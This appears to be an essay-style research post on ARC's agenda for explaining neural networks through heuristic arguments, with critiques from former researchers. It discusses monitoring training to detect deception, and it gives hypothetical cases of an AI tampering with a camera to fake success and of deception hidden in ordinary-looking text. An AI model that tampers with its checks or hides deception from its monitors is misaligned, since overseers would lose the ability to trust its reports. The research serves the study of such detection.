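Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC allows an estimator to learn such facts about real inputs from samples, on the grounds that the world has not been optimized to deceive us. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown centre, the estimator can use samples to estimate the centre and then calculate the network's average output. This can be more accurate than running the network on the same samples and averaging the outputs. ARC's reason for trusting samples seems weaker when some of the inputs come from people trying to make the network misbehave.

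### Obfuscated networks and the record of training

Even a good estimator needs advice about a structured network, and cryptography suggests that it may be impossible to find that advice by looking at the finished weights. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* scrambles programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible. ARC describes a stronger property, in which the scrambled code reveals only what one could learn by running it. Cryptographers have shown that this is impossible for some programs, but the weaker property still hides a great deal. If an adversary could scramble a network's weights like this, ARC expects that the usual analyses would be hopeless in the worst case.

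A scrambled program still has an explanation, and it can be short. Whoever scrambled the program could hand over the original and the random choices used to scramble it, and a checker could then repeat the process and compare the results. But this requires the cooperation of the person who scrambled it, who may have reasons to refuse.

ARC proposes taking the advice from the training process. A developer training a network can observe every step, and a monitoring program could record each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights. Nobody would then have to recover that structure from the finished network or trust the network's own explanation. The researcher who wrote the account believes that any test of a network's internals needs such monitoring to withstand an adversary.

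For AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, this advice might consist of the rules of the games, the training algorithm and the random numbers used in training, which together determine the whole network. This description is very short, but the only obvious way to use it is to repeat the training, so ARC considers adding longer descriptions that are faster to use.

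Monitoring would not eliminate selection. A complete record of training is far too large to serve as advice, so a program has to choose what to keep, and it may choose by optimizing a score. The plan also requires access to training from the start. If a company only adjusts a network that it trained years ago without monitoring, the early record is missing, and the company might have to train a new network from scratch.

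The more basic problem is that the monitoring program does not exist. ARC has no general way to encode structure and, as its researcher admits, no fully understood example to build on. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is a proposed tool for telling whether a particular output looks good for the right reasons. The researcher says he cannot begin to explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either.

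### The dispute over ARC's agenda

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its larger plan. He puts its chance of success at roughly zero, and says his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He still considers the plan worth having, and thinks the work may produce useful techniques.

One of his doubts involves the Hadamard conjecture. It says that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues found no simple heuristic argument for it. ARC therefore has to hope that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason it is true.

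He is more worried about what he calls empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote those words together, and nothing inside the network explains why they did. An explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, an explanation could also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, which would hide the deception it was supposed to reveal.

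A search for deeper explanations might go wrong in the opposite way. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two facts. A program rewarded for good explanations could use its whole budget working out that gravity explains both, and never reach the parts of the network that matter for safety. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search to the right questions.

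He also points out that people often explain events by somebody's goals. We expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. Suppose an AI system has to keep a diamond safe, and we judge its success by what a camera shows. If the camera shows the diamond, we can explain this by saying that the system is competent and wants the camera to show it. That explanation works equally well whether the system guarded the diamond or tampered with the camera.

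Jacob Hilton of ARC agreed that several of these objections were serious, and defended a smaller goal. He thought that if researchers could convincingly apply a formal framework for heuristic arguments to neural networks, it would probably be useful for something, even if the larger plan changed. Matolcsi replied that even this would require dealing with empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton largely conceded the point for any realistic use in alignment, though he still expected the problem to be easier once researchers had a working notion of explanation.

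In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer. In 2025 ARC had been prepared to treat some facts about computation as brute facts, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, but it now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone. An estimator should be able to predict, more accurately than by playing out games, how much less often a chess program wins without its queen. Only facts about the outside world may remain unexplained, and the estimator should favor simple ones. It could therefore adopt "Obama follows Barack" but would not adopt "This model always behaves well when asked to", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

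This view also removes the need to decide which details deserve an explanation. The single large explanation learned during training would cover the structure, and the estimator would spend more computing time on the unstructured details. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to give a substantive reply.

In principle, the new position answers his objection about brute facts. It is also easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity. But ARC now has to explain much more, namely all the learned structure in a network, and its clearest successes are with networks that have no learned structure.

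Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC, left thinking that it was a mistake to look for one theory that covered both proofs and statistical arguments. A conversation with Scott Aaronson partly changed his mind by persuading him that, under the no-coincidence principle, both have the task of explaining surprising properties of circuits. For example, a full account of why some circuits always output 0 needs both kinds of argument. One circuit might always output 0 because it outputs 1 only if it finds a counterexample to a true theorem, and explaining that takes a proof. Another might always output 0 because its output depends on only three input bits. Those bits have eight combinations, so a random rule has a 1 in 256 chance of always giving 0, and the explanation is statistical.

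Vaintrob still expects the most general versions of the idea to fail because of Gödel's theorem and cryptography. He doubts heuristic arguments will help much against deception that is cryptographically hard to detect, such as messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, though they might reveal its early stages during training. He would rather see ARC study particular systems under specific assumptions, and thinks it has begun to move in that direction.
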